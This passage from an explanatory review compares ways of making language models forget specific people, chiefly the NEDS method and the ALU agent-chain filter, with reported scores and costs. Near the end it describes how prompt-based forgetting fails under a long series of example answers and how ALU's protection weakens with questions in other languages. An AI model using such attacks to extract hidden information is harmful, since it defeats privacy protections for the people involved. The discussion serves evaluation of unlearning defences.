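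Dahal and colleagues attribute this to neighbours that are closely entangled with the target, but those are the neighbours such a method most needs to protect. Another possible explanation is that the retain set for RWKU came from tests of general ability, not from facts about the celebrities' neighbours, so the run may not have properly tested the central idea. The forget data were a pool of up to 5,000 texts, and it is unclear whether one run removed everybody. If it did, the comparison with NPO would be unfair to NEDS, because the NPO figures are averages over runs that each removed one person.

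It is also uncertain how much the choice of neighbours matters. Dahal and colleagues replaced 80 percent of them with random entities, and the score on facts to keep barely changed, from 0.882 to 0.894. They take this as a sign that the method tolerates poor neighbours. However, the models in this test had hardly forgotten anything, so there was little damage for good neighbours to prevent. The models' forgetting scores were between 0.062 and 0.088, while the untouched Llama model scored 0.074 in the main experiment.

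NEDS and SAUP also identify vulnerable knowledge in different ways. A knowledge graph lists connections that people have recorded, such as the one between a film and its director, so it would miss many of the overlaps that SAUP measures. A provider could check for hidden overlaps before unlearning and train on recorded neighbours during it, but neither paper tests the two together.

### Filtering the answers

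A provider can avoid interference in the weights altogether by not changing them. Sanyal and Mandal (2025), in *Agents Are All You Need for LLM Unlearning*, propose a system called ALU, which passes each answer through a chain of four language-model calls, or *agents*:

- The first answers the question normally, with no restrictions.
- The second looks for direct or indirect references to anybody on the list and writes five cleaned versions of the answer.
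- The third, which uses GPT-4o, rates each version from 1 to 5 for how well it hides the target and how useful it remains.
- The fourth combines the best versions, or refuses if their average rating is too low.

Suppose Stephen King is on the list and a user asks who wrote *The Shining*. The first agent answers "Stephen King", the second detects the name, and the user gets an evasive reply or a refusal. If the user asks who plays Jack Torrance, the answer "Jack Nicholson" reaches the user unchanged. If the first agent adds that King wrote the novel, the second can cut that clause and keep the rest.

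The amount of computation hardly depends on the length of the list because the list is just text that the agents read. Adding a person adds a few tokens and requires no training. The second agent writes new versions only for people mentioned in the answer, and a typical answer mentions few of them even if the list has 1,000 names. Sanyal and Mandal report that ALU takes 36 seconds for 200 targets and describe its running time as constant from 20 targets upwards. Over the same range, the running time of a simpler method that puts the unlearning instructions in the prompt rose from 9 seconds to 61.

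They also list NPO at 4,017 seconds, but that is the time for a training run, which the provider does once per batch. A filter has to run for every question. If the 36 seconds are the time for one answer, ALU would have used more computing time than NPO after about 112 questions. ALU's advantage is that a new request takes effect immediately.

The largest test on real people used the 100 people in WPU and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. ROUGE-L on questions about them fell from 1.000 to 0.000, while the score on facts to keep was 0.986. A single-model filter scored 0.115 on the questions about them and 0.553 on the facts to keep. In the same paper's charts, gradient ascent and NPO were less effective at forgetting and less resistant to attacks with 100 WPU people than with 20, and Who's Harry Potter lost response quality and utility. ALU stayed about level, as one would expect of a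 method in which the removals share no weights.

The test of ALU with a list of 1,000 names used TOFU's invented authors. Only 20, 50 or 100 of the names were actual targets, and the rest were dummies. ALU leaked little even with 980 dummies, which shows that a long list does not interfere much with the filter. However, the test did not require ALU to hide 1,000 people the model had information about.

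All the knowledge stays in the model. The first agent still states the fact in full when asked, and the system then hides it. Anyone who obtains the weights or can query the first agent directly gets the original answers, so the approach offers no protection for a model with downloadable weights. The third agent also receives the list of names and the draft answers. If that agent is GPT-4o, a provider other than OpenAI would be telling OpenAI who has asked to be forgotten.

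How well the filter resists attacks by users who see only the final answer depends on its design. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested a much simpler system, a prompt telling the model to act as if it did not know two listed people. Its forgetting score was 82.9 out of 100 on ordinary questions but dropped to 5.0 after a long series of example answers about other people. Averaged name replacement stayed at about 86 under the same attack. ALU should be harder to trick because its second agent examines the answer as well as the question. In a test on Harry Potter characters, its privacy score with GPT-4o fell only from 9.5 to 9.0 out of 10 under a similar attack. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the score fell from 8.5 to 6.0 when the questions were in other languages.

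Filtering can still damage knowledge about other people. A list of names alone cannot distinguish two people called Michael Jordan, and a filter that catches every indirect reference to King may also block facts about films based on his novels. When Sanyal and Mandal filtered hazardous chemistry, listing one compound also blocked answers to indirectly related questions, and the score on facts to keep was only 0.560. They consider this desirable for dangerous knowledge, but for a list of celebrities it would count as damage to neighbours. The provider could reverse the damage by taking a name off the list.
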